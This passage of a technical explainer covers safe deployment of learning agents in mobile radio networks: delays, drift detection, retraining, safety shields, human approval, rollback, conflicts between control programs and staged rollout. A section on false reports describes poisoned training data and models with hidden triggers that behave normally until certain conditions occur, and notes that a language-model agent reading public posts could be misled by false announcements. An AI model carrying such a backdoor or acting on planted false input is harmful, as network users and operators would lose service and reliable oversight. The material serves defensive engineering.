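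An agent trained without a delay would learn k = 1, the best value in its simulator. On a network with a one-step delay, the difference would then go 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and keep swinging. A sign of this fault is two neighbouring cells whose loads rise and fall in turn at a regular interval. With a delay of d steps, a full swing near the stability limit takes about 4d + 2 steps, or 90 minutes for a one-step delay and decisions every 15 minutes.

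The simplest remedy is to make each correction smaller. The agent can also wait until its last action shows up in the measurements before acting again, which restores the limit of 2 but slows the agent down. A third remedy is to include the agent's recent actions in its inputs. In the example, it would receive the measured difference of 10 along with the 12 it had already corrected, and calculate a current difference of −2. This works only if the phones moved as expected.

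These limits don't apply directly to a network, because a real agent won't correct a fixed fraction and new traffic keeps arriving. Engineers can find the limit for a particular policy by increasing the delay on its inputs in a simulator until the loads begin to swing.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Measurements can also be accurate and recent but come from conditions the agent was not trained for. Such a change in conditions is called drift. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, from real drift, in which the correct output for the same inputs changes.

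| Change | What the measurements may show | What has changed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd | More phones than in any training example | Mainly the inputs | Use cautious settings and keep the records for later training |
| A storm | Traffic shifts between cells and some sites stop reporting | The inputs and the effects of actions | Use cautious settings and don't retrain on storm data alone |
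| A software update | An indicator jumps at once in every updated cell | Perhaps only how the software calculates it | Correct the conversion first |
| A failed neighbour | The neighbour's figures stop or freeze | The effect of moving phones there | Remove that neighbour from the choices |

Drift may affect only certain cells or travel routes while the network as a whole appears stable, according to *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026). Network-wide averages are therefore a poor way to detect such drift.

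A model can also become outdated without any obvious sign. Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, simulated a program that predicts an upper limit for interference in the next time slot, so that the transmitter can add enough redundancy. The limit was supposed to hold in 99% of slots. After various kinds of drift, it held in only 59–75%, but the predicted limits still looked plausible. Lost packets would eventually have revealed the fault, but the program was meant to prevent those losses.

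### False alarms and late alarms

A drift detector compares live values with those from training and raises an alarm when the differences add up. One common method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), updates a total S at every step:

S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

Here z is the error of a prediction, measured in standard deviations and averaging 0 in normal conditions. Ordinary errors cancel out, and the 0.5 pulls S back towards zero. This version is designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the average error, after which S grows by about 0.5 per step. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

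Mahmood and colleagues cite a classical result that the average time between false alarms is at least about eʰ steps, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to h. With one check every 15 minutes, the approximate figures are as follows.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms in one cell | False alarms in 1,000 cells | Delay in detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
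| 5 | At least 1.5 days | Up to 650 a day | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | At least 229 days | Up to 4 a day | 5 hours |
| 15 | At least 93 years | Up to 1 a month | 7.5 hours |

A threshold that seems very cautious for one cell can still give the staff of a large network many false alarms to check. The figures also assume independent errors, but one unusual evening produces many large errors in a row, so a real network would have more false alarms. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the average error rises by only half a standard deviation, S has no tendency to grow, and an alarm at h = 10 would typically take more than a day.

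Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, criticize existing detectors for being too sensitive to noise. Newer ones may do better. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) tested two new detectors on data that identify a location by its radio signals. Neither raised a false alarm, and their F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the best older detector. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected. With no false alarms, these scores mean the new detectors missed about 11% and 21% of the cases that called for retraining.

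### When retraining helps

Retraining the model isn't always the right response to an alarm. The old model stays in service while its replacement is trained and installed, and *When to Retrain* (2026) says earlier research mostly ignored this delay. If a crowd that stays for three hours sets off the alarm and the replacement takes six, the crowd will have left before the new model is in service.

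Retraining only when a detector raises an alarm isn't clearly better than retraining on a schedule. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of capacity forecasts, the two approaches were about equally accurate in most cases, but monthly retraining did much better in one. In that case, the detector had been shifting its reference data to avoid repeated alarms, which can make it treat the new conditions as normal.

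In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2023) used more than four years of indicators from a major US operator. Their method identifies the inputs and periods that contribute most to drift, then drops some old data and gives other examples more weight. They report that it consistently beat scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining while retraining less often. The long record makes this unusually good evidence about predictions, but the study doesn't show how an agent acting on those predictions would have performed.

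Discarding all the old data after an alarm is risky. In simulations by Mahmood and colleagues, this made the predicted limits less reliable, because high interference is rare and the program needs old examples of it. They instead kept a fixed number of examples for each level of interference. An operator could similarly keep a fixed number of examples from storms and festivals.

In *ADORN*, Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026) trained a Q-learning agent to decide when to retrain a traffic forecaster. In tests with eight traffic patterns from Colosseum, retraining every time took eight rounds per episode, choosing at random took about four, and the agent learned to use one to three. Its reward favours retraining whenever the forecast error exceeds 25% and waiting otherwise. A simple rule with the same threshold would therefore earn the highest immediate reward every time, but the researchers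 didn't test one.

3GPP's specification TS 28.105 allows automatic retraining when a model's performance falls, according to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026). This saves work but needs care if the agent's own actions produced the new training data.

### How an agent can confirm its own mistakes

Suppose an agent puts a cell to sleep in the early morning whenever it forecasts a load below 18%. Each week it updates the forecast f from the recorded load y:

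f ← 0.8f + 0.2y

The forecast is 15%, which used to be correct, so the cell sleeps. A new factory then opens nearby, and the cell would carry a load of 40% if it were awake. But a sleeping cell carries no traffic, so the records show a load of 0%. The forecast falls to 12%, then to 9.6% and 7.7%, and the agent becomes more certain that nobody needs the cell. (These figures are illustrative.)

More data of the same kind won't correct the error, and neither will an ordinary accuracy test. The agent predicts a low load, puts the cell to sleep and then records a low load, so its forecasts appear to improve.

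The first remedy is to record a sleeping cell's load as unknown, not zero, so that the forecast stays at 15%. The second is to keep the cell awake now and then regardless of the forecast; the only drawback is the extra energy used. A single week awake would raise the forecast to 20%, above the threshold, and the agent would then leave the cell on and keep learning from its measured load. An operator can also keep a few cells under the baseline policy and test every retrained version of the agent on their records, because the agent's actions have influenced those records much less.

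### Learning agents at Open RAN edges

In *Towards Practical Operation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Real-World Network Management* (2024, later revised), Li, Madhukumar and colleagues examined several of these problems on physical equipment. They linked servers at three sites in Bristol and trained agents to allocate computing power and link capacity at the edge of the network, close to the base stations. The agents didn't control radio settings.

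Many simulators advance in equal steps, but requests on a live network may arrive in bursts or not at all for a while. With this irregular timing, a discount factor applied per decision no longer corresponds to a fixed period of time. If γ = 0.9, a reward ten decisions ahead counts for about 35% of its value, whether those decisions take one second or one hour. Engineers can avoid this problem by discounting according to elapsed time.

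Li and colleagues instead gave their agent a forecast of when requests would arrive and how much computing they would need. On a system of eight virtual machines, this cut average latency by 35% compared with the same kind of agent without forecasts. The requests followed the timing of jobs in Google's data centres, so they may not have resembled traffic from phones.

In the researchers' second experiment, services with different requirements came and went, which changed the set of available actions. They gave each service its own agent. They started each new agent from a weighted average of the existing agents' parameters, giving more weight to agents for similar services, much as CaRL does for new areas. This cut training time and energy use by about half compared with training from scratch.

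The third problem was exploration and the interruptions it causes. Training from scratch with five services took 44.5 hours. Agents that trained in a simulator first needed 44% less exploration on the real equipment and reached a similar reward. If the same saving applied to the 44.5-hour run, it would still take about 25 hours, a long time to experiment on paying customers.

The study shows that these remedies can work on real servers, where changes take time to carry out, but it involved no real customers or live radio traffic. Li and colleagues left delayed rewards as an open problem. They suggested using predicted rewards until the real ones arrive, then correcting the earlier estimates.

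### False reports and poisoned training data

Some wrong measurements are deliberate. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) rates the impact of false indicators on a RAN controller as high for traffic steering, since false values cause improper handovers, and moderate for service guarantees on network slices.

*Rogue Cell* (2025) measured how false reports affect traffic steering in a testbed with a simulated radio network. On average, a cell that sent them received about three and a half times as many users as it should have (248.5% more). This matters most where several operators share a controller and don't fully trust one another.

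The same study tested a detector that classified reports as trusted or untrusted with 99.2% accuracy. That figure could be misleading on a live network, where false reports are probably much rarer than in a test. If one report in 10,000 is false and the detector wrongly flags 0.8% of honest ones, it will flag about 80 honest reports for each false one. It may also flag honest reports from a stadium because they are unusual. A flag is therefore a better reason to look for other evidence than to cut off a cell.

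Screening measurements also takes time. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) puts the detector in a separate xApp, which checks measurements before other programs use them. The operator can let the most urgent programs read the raw data directly to avoid this delay, but those programs then lose the protection and need simple checks of their own.

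False training data can do more lasting harm, because its effect remains after the false reports stop. Mayhoub and colleagues describe research in which poisoned data also distorted the choice of inputs and training settings. They also describe models with a hidden trigger, which behave normally until particular conditions occur. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to find such a fault.

Operators need to protect the whole training process. They can record where each batch of data came from, restrict who can change it and keep an older, trusted set of records for testing. They can also limit the influence of any one site, for example by using the median of the sites' measurements instead of the mean. If nine sites report a value of 1 and a tenth reports 101, the mean is 11 but the median is still 1. However, the median would also ignore a real change at a single site.

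### Checks before each decision

Mayhoub and colleagues recommend that control programs validate the quality and timeliness of their inputs. Four checks are quick enough for an xApp or rApp to run before most decisions.

| Check | Example of a rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Reject a load figure more than one decision interval old | An old value with a new timestamp |
| Range | Reject a load above 100% or a signal strength of 0 dBm | A false value within the normal range |
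| Completeness | Require figures from every cell the action would affect | Phones that cannot connect and so are not counted |
| Agreement with neighbours | Compare the handovers A counts to B with those B counts from A | A fault or false report that affects both cells |

The age limit for measurements should depend on how strongly the policy reacts to them. In the load-balancing example, a policy that corrects 80% of the difference is stable with a one-step delay, where the correction must stay below 100%, but not with a two-step delay, where it must stay below 61.8%. The policy should make a smaller correction on older data, or none.

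The range check needs two sets of limits. Values outside the physical limits are errors. Values that are physically possible but outside the range of the training data may be correct, in which case the operator can't rely on the policy. A value that repeats exactly for hours is also suspect, even if it is within both sets of limits, because real traffic fluctuates.

Strict checks can reject good inputs. If each of the four checks wrongly rejects 1% of good inputs, independently of the others, together they will block about 3.9% of decisions, or nearly four a day for an agent that acts every 15 minutes. This does little harm if the fallback setting is acceptable. Engineers should log every rejection with its reason, because a rise in rejections in one group of cells may be the first sign of a failed link, a software change or drift.

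## Limiting the agent's actions and resolving conflicts between controllers

An agent can make a bad decision even when its measurements are good, so the operator also has to limit its actions. The table lists these limits in the order they apply to an action, with example rules for an agent that adjusts antenna tilt.

| Limit | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Keep the angle between 2° and 10° | Wrong units and absurd outputs | Permitted angles that are harmful in combination |
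| Largest change per step | Move at most 1° per decision | A sudden jump after a corrupted input | Many small steps in the wrong direction |
| Shield | Block changes that may reduce throughput | Harm that its predictor can foresee | Conditions in which the predictor is wrong |
| Human approval | Ask an engineer before changing cells near a hospital | Facts missing from the data, such as planned building work | A rare error among many routine requests |
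| Monitoring | Raise an alarm if throughput falls by 20% | Large losses that nobody predicted | Small losses, and phones that cannot connect |
| Return to known settings | Restore last week's angles | Continuing harm from a reversible change | Calls already lost, and users who have moved |

### Ranges and step sizes

An allowed range usually covers one parameter. Suppose two antennas, each mounted 30 metres up, face each other 550 metres apart. At a tilt of 4°, the centre of each beam lands about 429 metres away, and at 10° it lands about 170 metres away. Either antenna can safely use 10° if the other stays at 4°. If both use 10°, the beams' centres land 210 metres apart and the area between them may lose coverage. The operator therefore needs some limits that apply to pairs or groups of cells.

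Step limits have a similar weakness because small changes add up. An agent that changes an antenna's tilt by 1° every 15 minutes can go from 4° to 10° in 90 minutes, long before a loss of coverage shows up in the measurements. A second limit on the total change per day would prevent this. It would also slow useful changes, such as tilting an antenna upwards to cover for a failed neighbour, so the operator may want a separate, tested set of limits for emergencies.

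If a limit changes an action, the training log must contain the action the network carried out. Suppose the agent proposes a change of 5° and the limit reduces it to 1°. If the log pairs the result of the 1° change with the proposed 5°, the agent will learn that large changes are harmless.

### A shield and its predictor

A shield is a separate component that checks each of the agent's actions before it reaches the network and can block or replace it. A constrained Markov decision process, by contrast, usually limits only a policy's average cost.

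A simple shield could allow a change if the lower 95% bound on its predicted improvement is above −0.5%:

m − 1.645 s > −0.5%

Here m is the predicted improvement and s is the standard error of the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed and s is correct, the true improvement falls below the bound 5% of the time. If a change has a predicted improvement of 2% with a standard error of 1.5 points, the bound is −0.47% and the shield allows the change. With a standard error of 2 points, the bound is −1.29% and the shield blocks it.

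The rule allows small losses, which can accumulate. A change with a predicted loss of 0.3% and a standard error of 0.1 points has a bound of −0.46% and passes. Ten such changes in a row would add up to a loss of about 3%. To prevent this, the shield should compare each proposal with the baseline policy's settings, not with the settings left by the agent's last change.

The shield can be no more reliable than its predictor. If the predictor's stated standard error is 1.5 points, the shield passes any change with a predicted improvement above about 1.97%. The table shows how often two kinds of change would pass with three predictors. All figures are illustrative.

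| Predictor | Harmful changes that pass (true effect −2%) | Good changes that pass (true effect +2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors as large as stated | 0.4% | 51% |
| Errors twice as large as stated | 9% | 50% |
| Predictions 3 points too high | 26% | 98% |

Even with an accurate predictor, the shield blocks about half of the good changes. With the predictor that is always too optimistic, it allows nearly all of them, so engineers who judged the shield by how rarely it blocks a good change would choose the most dangerous predictor.

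The second and third predictors give the same standard error as the first, so the fault doesn't show in the shield's calculation. Engineers have to find it by comparing past predictions with measured results, especially for unusual changes. They should also avoid training the agent and the predictor on the same simulator or records. If both have learned to rate a harmful tilt as good, the shield will approve it.

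### Ericsson's architecture for antenna tilt

Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues at Ericsson presented an early shield for mobile networks in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020). They defined an action as safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline known to be acceptable.

In their design, one or more learning agents and one or more baseline policies propose tilt changes. The shield receives all the proposals and is the only component that can change the network. A replaceable module called the safety logic determines which proposal the shield carries out. The shield then sends the agents and baselines the action it took and the result, so the agents don't learn from actions that never happened. Several baselines are useful because a rule may be safe in only one part of the network. SPIBB, which keeps the baseline's choices where records are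 scarce, fits the same design with one agent and one baseline.

Aumayr and colleagues tested two kinds of safety logic. The first uses a neural network that predicts a cell's coverage, capacity and signal quality after each proposed change. The shield carries out the proposal with the best prediction. For example, if the predicted coverage risk is 0.30 for the agent's proposal and 0.25 for the baseline's, the shield carries out the baseline's. Unlike the 95% rule, this comparison doesn't account for uncertainty, so the shield would choose a proposal with a risk of 0.249 over one with a risk of 0.250 even if the difference were noise.

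The second logic is better described as a gradual handover than as a shield, because it doesn't evaluate individual actions. It follows a baseline with probability k and the agent otherwise. At first k is close to 1. Every two episodes, the program compares the average reward with that of the preceding episodes and lowers k by 0.1 if the reward has not fallen, so the agent could gain full control after about 20 episodes. The printed rule never raises k, so a period of easy traffic could permanently give more control to an agent that hasn't improved.

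The researchers tested the architecture only in a simulated city with seven base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 phones, running each experiment with six random starting points. An unrestricted DQN agent began with much worse coverage and rewards than the operator's existing rule. With the predictor, the agent followed the rule closely and slightly outperformed it early on. With the gradual handover, it followed the rule at first and later earned higher rewards. An agent trained by another method showed the same pattern. Shielding slightly delayed the agents' learning.

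They also gave the shield a second, weaker baseline, which a DQN agent had learned from old records. The predictor could still choose the better proposal in each state. With the gradual handover, the agent learned faster when the shield gave more weight to the better baseline.

These results support using a shield during early training, when an agent makes its worst mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the shield would protect a live network, because the predictor was trained on data from the same simulator used to test it. Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge that it would be less accurate on unfamiliar data. They also found that a predictor trained on records from a real network performed about as well, but they give no figures. The paper reports average rewards and risks, but not how many harmful changes the shield let through.

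The predictor's inputs, as printed, include a cell's coverage, capacity, quality and proposed change, but not its current tilt, so two antennas at 2° and 14° with the same indicators and proposed change would get the same prediction. The inputs also omit the changes proposed for neighbouring cells, although all 21 cells can change in the same step. The agents used a discount factor of zero and the predictor covered only one step, so neither accounted for delayed harm.

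### What a person can approve in time

Approval is useful when an engineer has information that the shield lacks, such as that a neighbouring mast will be out of service tomorrow. But an operator can't have people check every decision. An agent that acts every 15 minutes in 1,000 cells makes 96,000 decisions a day. If each review took two minutes, checking them all would take 400 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 1% needed approval, four people could review them.

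Those four people would still have to approve 960 requests a day. If one in 1,000 is harmful, they would see about one harmful request a day among hundreds of harmless ones, and could easily approve it out of habit. Each request should therefore show the predicted effect, its uncertainty, the cells affected and how to undo the change. Engineers can occasionally include a harmful test request that never reaches the network, to check whether reviewers notice it.

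Approval also adds delay. In the earlier load-balancing example, an agent that corrects 80% of the difference between two cells is stable with a 15-minute delay but not with a 30-minute one. If staff take 15 minutes to approve each correction while the agent keeps proposing new ones, a stable policy can become unstable. Each request should expire after a set time, and the agent should not propose another correction until it has accounted for the first.

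The faster the decision, the earlier people have to make their contribution.

| Decision | Time between decisions | What a person can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Link adaptation | About 1 millisecond or less | Each new version of the policy |
| Handovers steered by an xApp | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Permitted settings and conditions for stopping the program |
| Handover offsets set by an rApp | Minutes to hours | Individual changes outside the usual range |
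| Tilt, or switching off a whole cell | Minutes to days | Individual changes, or a plan for several cells |

An antenna can usually keep its old tilt angle for another hour while a change awaits approval. But after a neighbouring site fails, an hour's wait could leave people without service, so the operator should approve the emergency response in advance.

### RAN Guardian and critical changes

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is a language-model agent that prepares the radio network for crowds. According to Deutsche Telekom, it is built with Google's Gemini 2.5 model and consists of three agents. The first searches public directories and social media for events in Germany, then estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas have enough capacity, monitors the network and recommends changes. The third makes those changes, such as reallocating network resources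 or changing the configuration, and records the results. Deutsche Telekom's *AI Agents* adds that the system can switch off some frequency bands in quiet periods.

The company has used it at large events and Christmas markets, according to RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom pushes AI at MWC 2026* (2026). TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) gives the company's figure of 237,000 events identified so far that year, and says the rollout to other countries would start with the Czech Republic and Croatia. MINDR is a related system that covers the whole network, including the cables and the core.

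Deutsche Telekom's claims about the time saved vary. According to its announcement that the system was live, work that took roughly an hour now takes a few minutes. In TelecomTV's article, the time fell from "hours" to about a minute, an improvement of more than 95%. Both claims concern staff time or response time, and neither shows whether people at the events had faster connections or fewer dropped calls. Identifying an event also doesn't mean that the agent changed the network for it.

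In October 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported that the company was retaining human approval for "critical changes". It is unclear which changes count as critical. Switching off a frequency band seems more critical than moving spare capacity to a Christmas market, but the operator may classify them differently. The company's earlier announcement mentions no approval step and describes the third agent as carrying out changes itself. An operator that uses "critical" in its own rules should define it by measurable facts, such as the number of users affected, whether emergency calls could fail and how long the change would take to undo.

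RAN Guardian shows that approval and speed don't always conflict. If the agent finds a concert a week in advance, an engineer has time to check the plan. But if a crowd gathers unexpectedly and approval takes 20 minutes, cutting preparation from an hour to a minute saves 39 minutes overall, compared with 59 without the approval step. Approving a small set of temporary changes in advance would avoid most of that delay.

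A language-model agent needs the other limits too. RAN Guardian reads public posts, so a false announcement could lead it to prepare for a crowd that never comes. Deutsche Telekom says the agent checks the information automatically, but doesn't explain how. A conventional program should check the agent's command against the permitted range and step size, however convincing the language model's explanation is.

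Operators are still working out how much freedom to give these agents. InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026) reports on a study by the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance, an association of operators. The alliance's chairman, Laurent Leboucher of Orange, called for safeguards and human intervention when needed, but said operators would have to take controlled risks as they learn. The alliance expects adoption to depend more on reliable supporting systems than on the abilities of individual models.

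### Monitoring and the limits of rollback

Lu and colleagues say that a policy trained in simulation needs monitoring and rollback, among other things, once it is in service. Monitoring works best for large, quick losses. Suppose a cell's throughput normally varies with a standard deviation of 10% between 15-minute intervals. If the errors are independent and the alarm is set at three standard errors, detecting a 20% fall takes three intervals, but detecting a 2% fall takes 225 intervals, or more than two days. The monitored indicators, like the reward, need to include failed connection attempts.

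Rollback restores settings that worked before, but it can fail if the effect of a change appears late. Suppose complaints reveal a coverage gap two days after an agent lowered an antenna's beam. The agent may have changed six neighbouring antennas since then. The old angle worked with the neighbours' old settings, so restoring it alone may not close the gap. The operator should store the whole group's settings and be able to restore them together.

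Restoring the old settings also doesn't return users to their original cell. Suppose a phone receives its serving cell at −95 dBm and a neighbour at −97 dBm, with a handover margin of 3 dB. It normally stays where it is, but if an agent raises the neighbour's offset to 6 dB, the phone moves, because −97 + 6 is greater than −95 + 3. When the operator resets the offset to zero, the phone doesn't return, because −95 is less than −97 + 3. The operator may have to return phones moved this way gradually, since moving them all at once could overload the first cell.

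A bad configuration might cut the link between a base station and its controller, so that the command to undo it never arrives. A timer in the base station can help by restoring the old settings unless the controller confirms the new ones within, say, ten minutes. The timer works only if the base station is still working, and it would also undo a good change if the link failed for another reason.

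A setting that worked last month can be harmful today if a neighbouring cell has since closed. Before an automatic rollback, the program should check that the old settings are still suitable, or use a fallback that engineers have tested for the current layout.

### How control programs conflict

A program can stay within its own limits and still interfere with another. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, divides such conflicts into three types. The examples below involve an energy-saving program and a load balancer.

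| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Both programs set the same parameter | One puts cell B to sleep and the other wakes it |
| Indirect | They set different parameters that affect each other or the same indicator, through a known link | One lowers B's transmission power while the other moves phones to B |
| Implicit | The settings affect each other through a link nobody has recorded | B's sleep causes dropped calls between cells A and C, and the load balancer responds by changing the offset between them |

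The direct conflict can continue indefinitely. Suppose the energy-saving program puts B to sleep whenever A could carry both cells' traffic at under 85% load, and the load balancer wakes B and divides the traffic whenever A is above 70%. If the total traffic is 80% of one cell's capacity, each program will keep undoing the other's decision. Lowering the 85% threshold to below 70% prevents the cycle, but someone has to compare the two rules to notice the problem.

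Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what the operator knows. An implicit conflict becomes indirect once engineers have discovered and recorded the link, though not everyone uses the terms this way. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) classes as implicit a conflict in which one program changes a cell's bandwidth and so affects another that divides the cell's capacity. Engineers already know that link, so many would call the conflict indirect.

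*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes a way to use this knowledge while the network is running. A database records which program controls each parameter, which indicators each parameter affects, and which program is responsible for each indicator. If an indicator worsens, the system looks for recent changes with a known link to it. If it finds an effect without a recorded link, it classifies the conflict as implicit. A crowd or a fault could worsen the indicator around the time of a change, so timing alone doesn't prove that a program caused the problem.

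### What PACIFISTA tests before deployment

In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) proposed testing each program separately before combining them. They ran programs on the Colosseum emulator with one base station and six phones. One program assigned few resources to a group of users to save energy, while another assigned many to maximize throughput. Alone, the throughput program delivered a median of about 4 Mbit/s. When both ran together, neither achieved its goal, because throughput fell by about half and the network used more resources than with the energy-saving program alone.

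Every 250 milliseconds, each of these two programs drew an allocation at random around a fixed average, low for one and high for the other. Real control programs would respond to the traffic, so the 50% loss illustrates a conflict but doesn't predict how large the loss would be on a live network. Elsewhere the researchers report losses of 16% for programs with similar goals and up to 30% for conflicting ones.

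PACIFISTA first records how often each program chooses each setting and what happens to the performance indicators. It then compares the distributions for two programs. One measure is the largest difference, at any level, between the two programs' shares of values at or below that level. This measure is good at detecting a difference but poor at showing its size. If one program always assigns 5 resource blocks, the measure is at its maximum of 1 whether the other always assigns 10 or always assigns 40.

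A second measure uses the area between the two distributions, divided by the span of values. With a span of 50 blocks, that ratio is 0.1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. PACIFISTA takes the square root of the ratio and averages the results over the chosen indicators to get a severity score between 0 and 1.

The operator gives each program a priority and sets the highest conflict severity it will accept. PACIFISTA first admits programs without conflicts, then considers the others in order of priority. For a group of high-speed data users, the severity scores were 0.21 between programs 1 and 2, 0.28 between 2 and 3, and 0.35 between 1 and 3. With a limit of 0.3, programs 1 and 3 could not run together. The operator could run programs 1 and 2 if program 1 came first, or programs 2 and 3 if program 3 came first and program 2 second.

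Profiling each program separately greatly reduces testing. Twenty programs need 20 profiles for each set of network conditions, whereas testing every pair would take 190 experiments. The researchers point out that profiles from one set of conditions may not apply in another, because the energy-saving and throughput programs can behave similarly when traffic is low. Profiles from an inaccurate simulator will also be inaccurate.

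PACIFISTA's comparison can miss conflicts even with perfect profiles. Suppose two programs each assign 10 blocks half the time and 40 blocks the other half. Their distributions are identical, so the difference is zero. But if one assigns 10 whenever the other assigns 40, their assignments always conflict. PACIFISTA also compares programs two at a time, so it could miss a problem that occurs only when three run together.

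### When programs act at different speeds

The original PACIFISTA scores don't predict how well the network will perform when conflicting programs run together. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, added a method for this. When two programs set the same parameter, the most recent command stays in force, so a program that sends commands more often has more influence. If τᵢ is the time between program i's commands, its weight is

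wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ (1/τⱼ)

A program that acts every 0.1 seconds would have a weight of 98% against one that acts every 5 seconds. If two programs act equally often, their weights are equal and the setting may swing back and forth. The network's predicted distribution is the weighted average of the programs' separate distributions.

The exact timing of commands also matters. Suppose programs A and B each send one command per second, with B's always arriving 200 milliseconds after A's. A's command is then in force for 200 milliseconds and B's for 800. The researchers propose correcting for this with "effective" periods of 0.2 seconds for A and 0.8 for B, but the printed formula would then give the larger weight to A, whose commands are in force for less time. Weighting each program directly by the time its commands stay in force avoids this error.

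They tested the method on Colosseum with one base station, three phones and three combinations of timing. By the area measure, every prediction was within 0.12 of the measured result. By the other measure, predictions of the amount of data waiting to be sent were off by 0.18 to 0.28, more than the 0.13 difference between the separate programs. A weighted average always lies between the two separate distributions, so an error that large means the network behaved in a way with both programs running that it did with neither alone.

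Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become less accurate when programs react strongly to each other. This limits its use for learning agents, which may change their behaviour because another program is present.

### Priorities, joint training or testing

Fixed priorities are the simplest way to settle a direct conflict. The operator could let the load balancer overrule the energy-saving program in the daytime and reverse the order at night. Without such a rule, the faster program has priority by default. But if a program has low priority, its changes may never take effect, and a priority for one parameter doesn't resolve a conflict between programs that change different parameters.

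In joint training, the agents learn together and can share a reward. The energy-saving agent could learn to leave B awake when the load balancer will soon need it. Brach del Prever and colleagues note in *PACIFISTA* that joint training requires coordination, which is difficult when several suppliers develop programs separately. Adding or updating one program could also mean retraining the others. Their 2026 paper describes distilling several programs into one model instead, but someone still has to check that the combined model behaves as intended.

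Testing before deployment suits programs from different suppliers because it requires only observing their behaviour, not access to their code or training data. Newer methods also try to identify the cause of a conflict. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* uses causal analysis, and *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes GRAPHICA, which trains a neural network to recognize all three types of conflict and the programs responsible. Training examples can be scarce because, according to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), running several programs together doesn't guarantee that indirect or implicit conflicts will appear.

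Other systems resolve conflicts while the network is running. The 2026 study of conflict impact describes one that researchers tested in simulation and later with ordinary smartphones. The system improved performance in both tests but handled only direct conflicts. Another system, COMIX, tries each proposed resolution in a digital twin before applying it, so its safety again depends on the twin's predictions.

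An operator could start with two fixed rules for the energy-saving program and the load balancer. The load balancer must not send phones to a cell that is about to sleep, and the energy-saving program must not switch off a cell that has just received phones. These rules prevent the most obvious harm without retraining. The operator should then test the programs together at the speeds they will run at in service, and include traffic levels close to the thresholds where their decisions change.

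## Introducing the agent in stages and measuring its effect

An operator can prevent obvious harm by limiting an agent's individual actions. To find out whether the agent improves the network, the operator also has to let it control some live cells and estimate how those cells would have performed without it. The operator should start with only a few cells, because the first live test may expose a serious fault.

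### Four stages with written conditions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends six steps: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin, shadow mode, a limited release with safeguards, and full deployment once the team has tested monitoring and rollback. In shadow mode, the agent runs on live measurements but the network doesn't carry out its actions. An operator that has finished its simulator tests can organize the rest into four stages. The table gives example conditions for an agent that sets handover offsets.

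| Stage | What the agent does | Advance if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on records | Proposes offsets for past conditions | Every proposal is within the limits | Many proposals are for settings the records don't cover |
| Shadow mode | Proposes offsets from live measurements | For four weeks, 99.9% of proposals arrive in time and the shield blocks under 1% | Inputs go missing, or proposals change abruptly after a software update |
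| A few cells under supervision | Controls 20 cells while engineers watch | After four weeks, the data rule out a rise in dropped calls of more than 0.05 percentage points | A cell stops carrying traffic, or the group drops over 0.5% of calls in a day |
| Wider use | Controls more groups of cells each month | Each group and its neighbours meet a stricter limit on dropped calls | Any group or its neighbours meet a condition for stopping |

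The operator should write these conditions down before each stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on an agent can easily excuse a week of poor results. Lu and colleagues found studies that support moving from offline tests through testbeds to limited live use, but no common protocol for deciding when a policy may advance. They recommend recording the policy's version with its observations, actions and outcomes, so that engineers can tell which version caused a change.

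*MANATEE* (2026) describes a platform that automates the release of new xApps. It moves traffic from the old version to the new one in steps and checks the new version at each step. If performance falls, errors appear or a health check fails, the platform returns to the old version. These checks work well for a program that crashes or responds too slowly, but they would miss a coverage gap that takes two days to appear unless each step lasts longer than that.

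The length of each step and the rollback margin are hard to choose. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions can shift during the comparison, and that the same drift may have corrupted the new version. It treats both values as variables to test rather than setting them by custom. An operator could apply different margins to old records from weeks when nobody had changed anything, and count how often each would have stopped a trial.

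### What replay and shadow mode can't show

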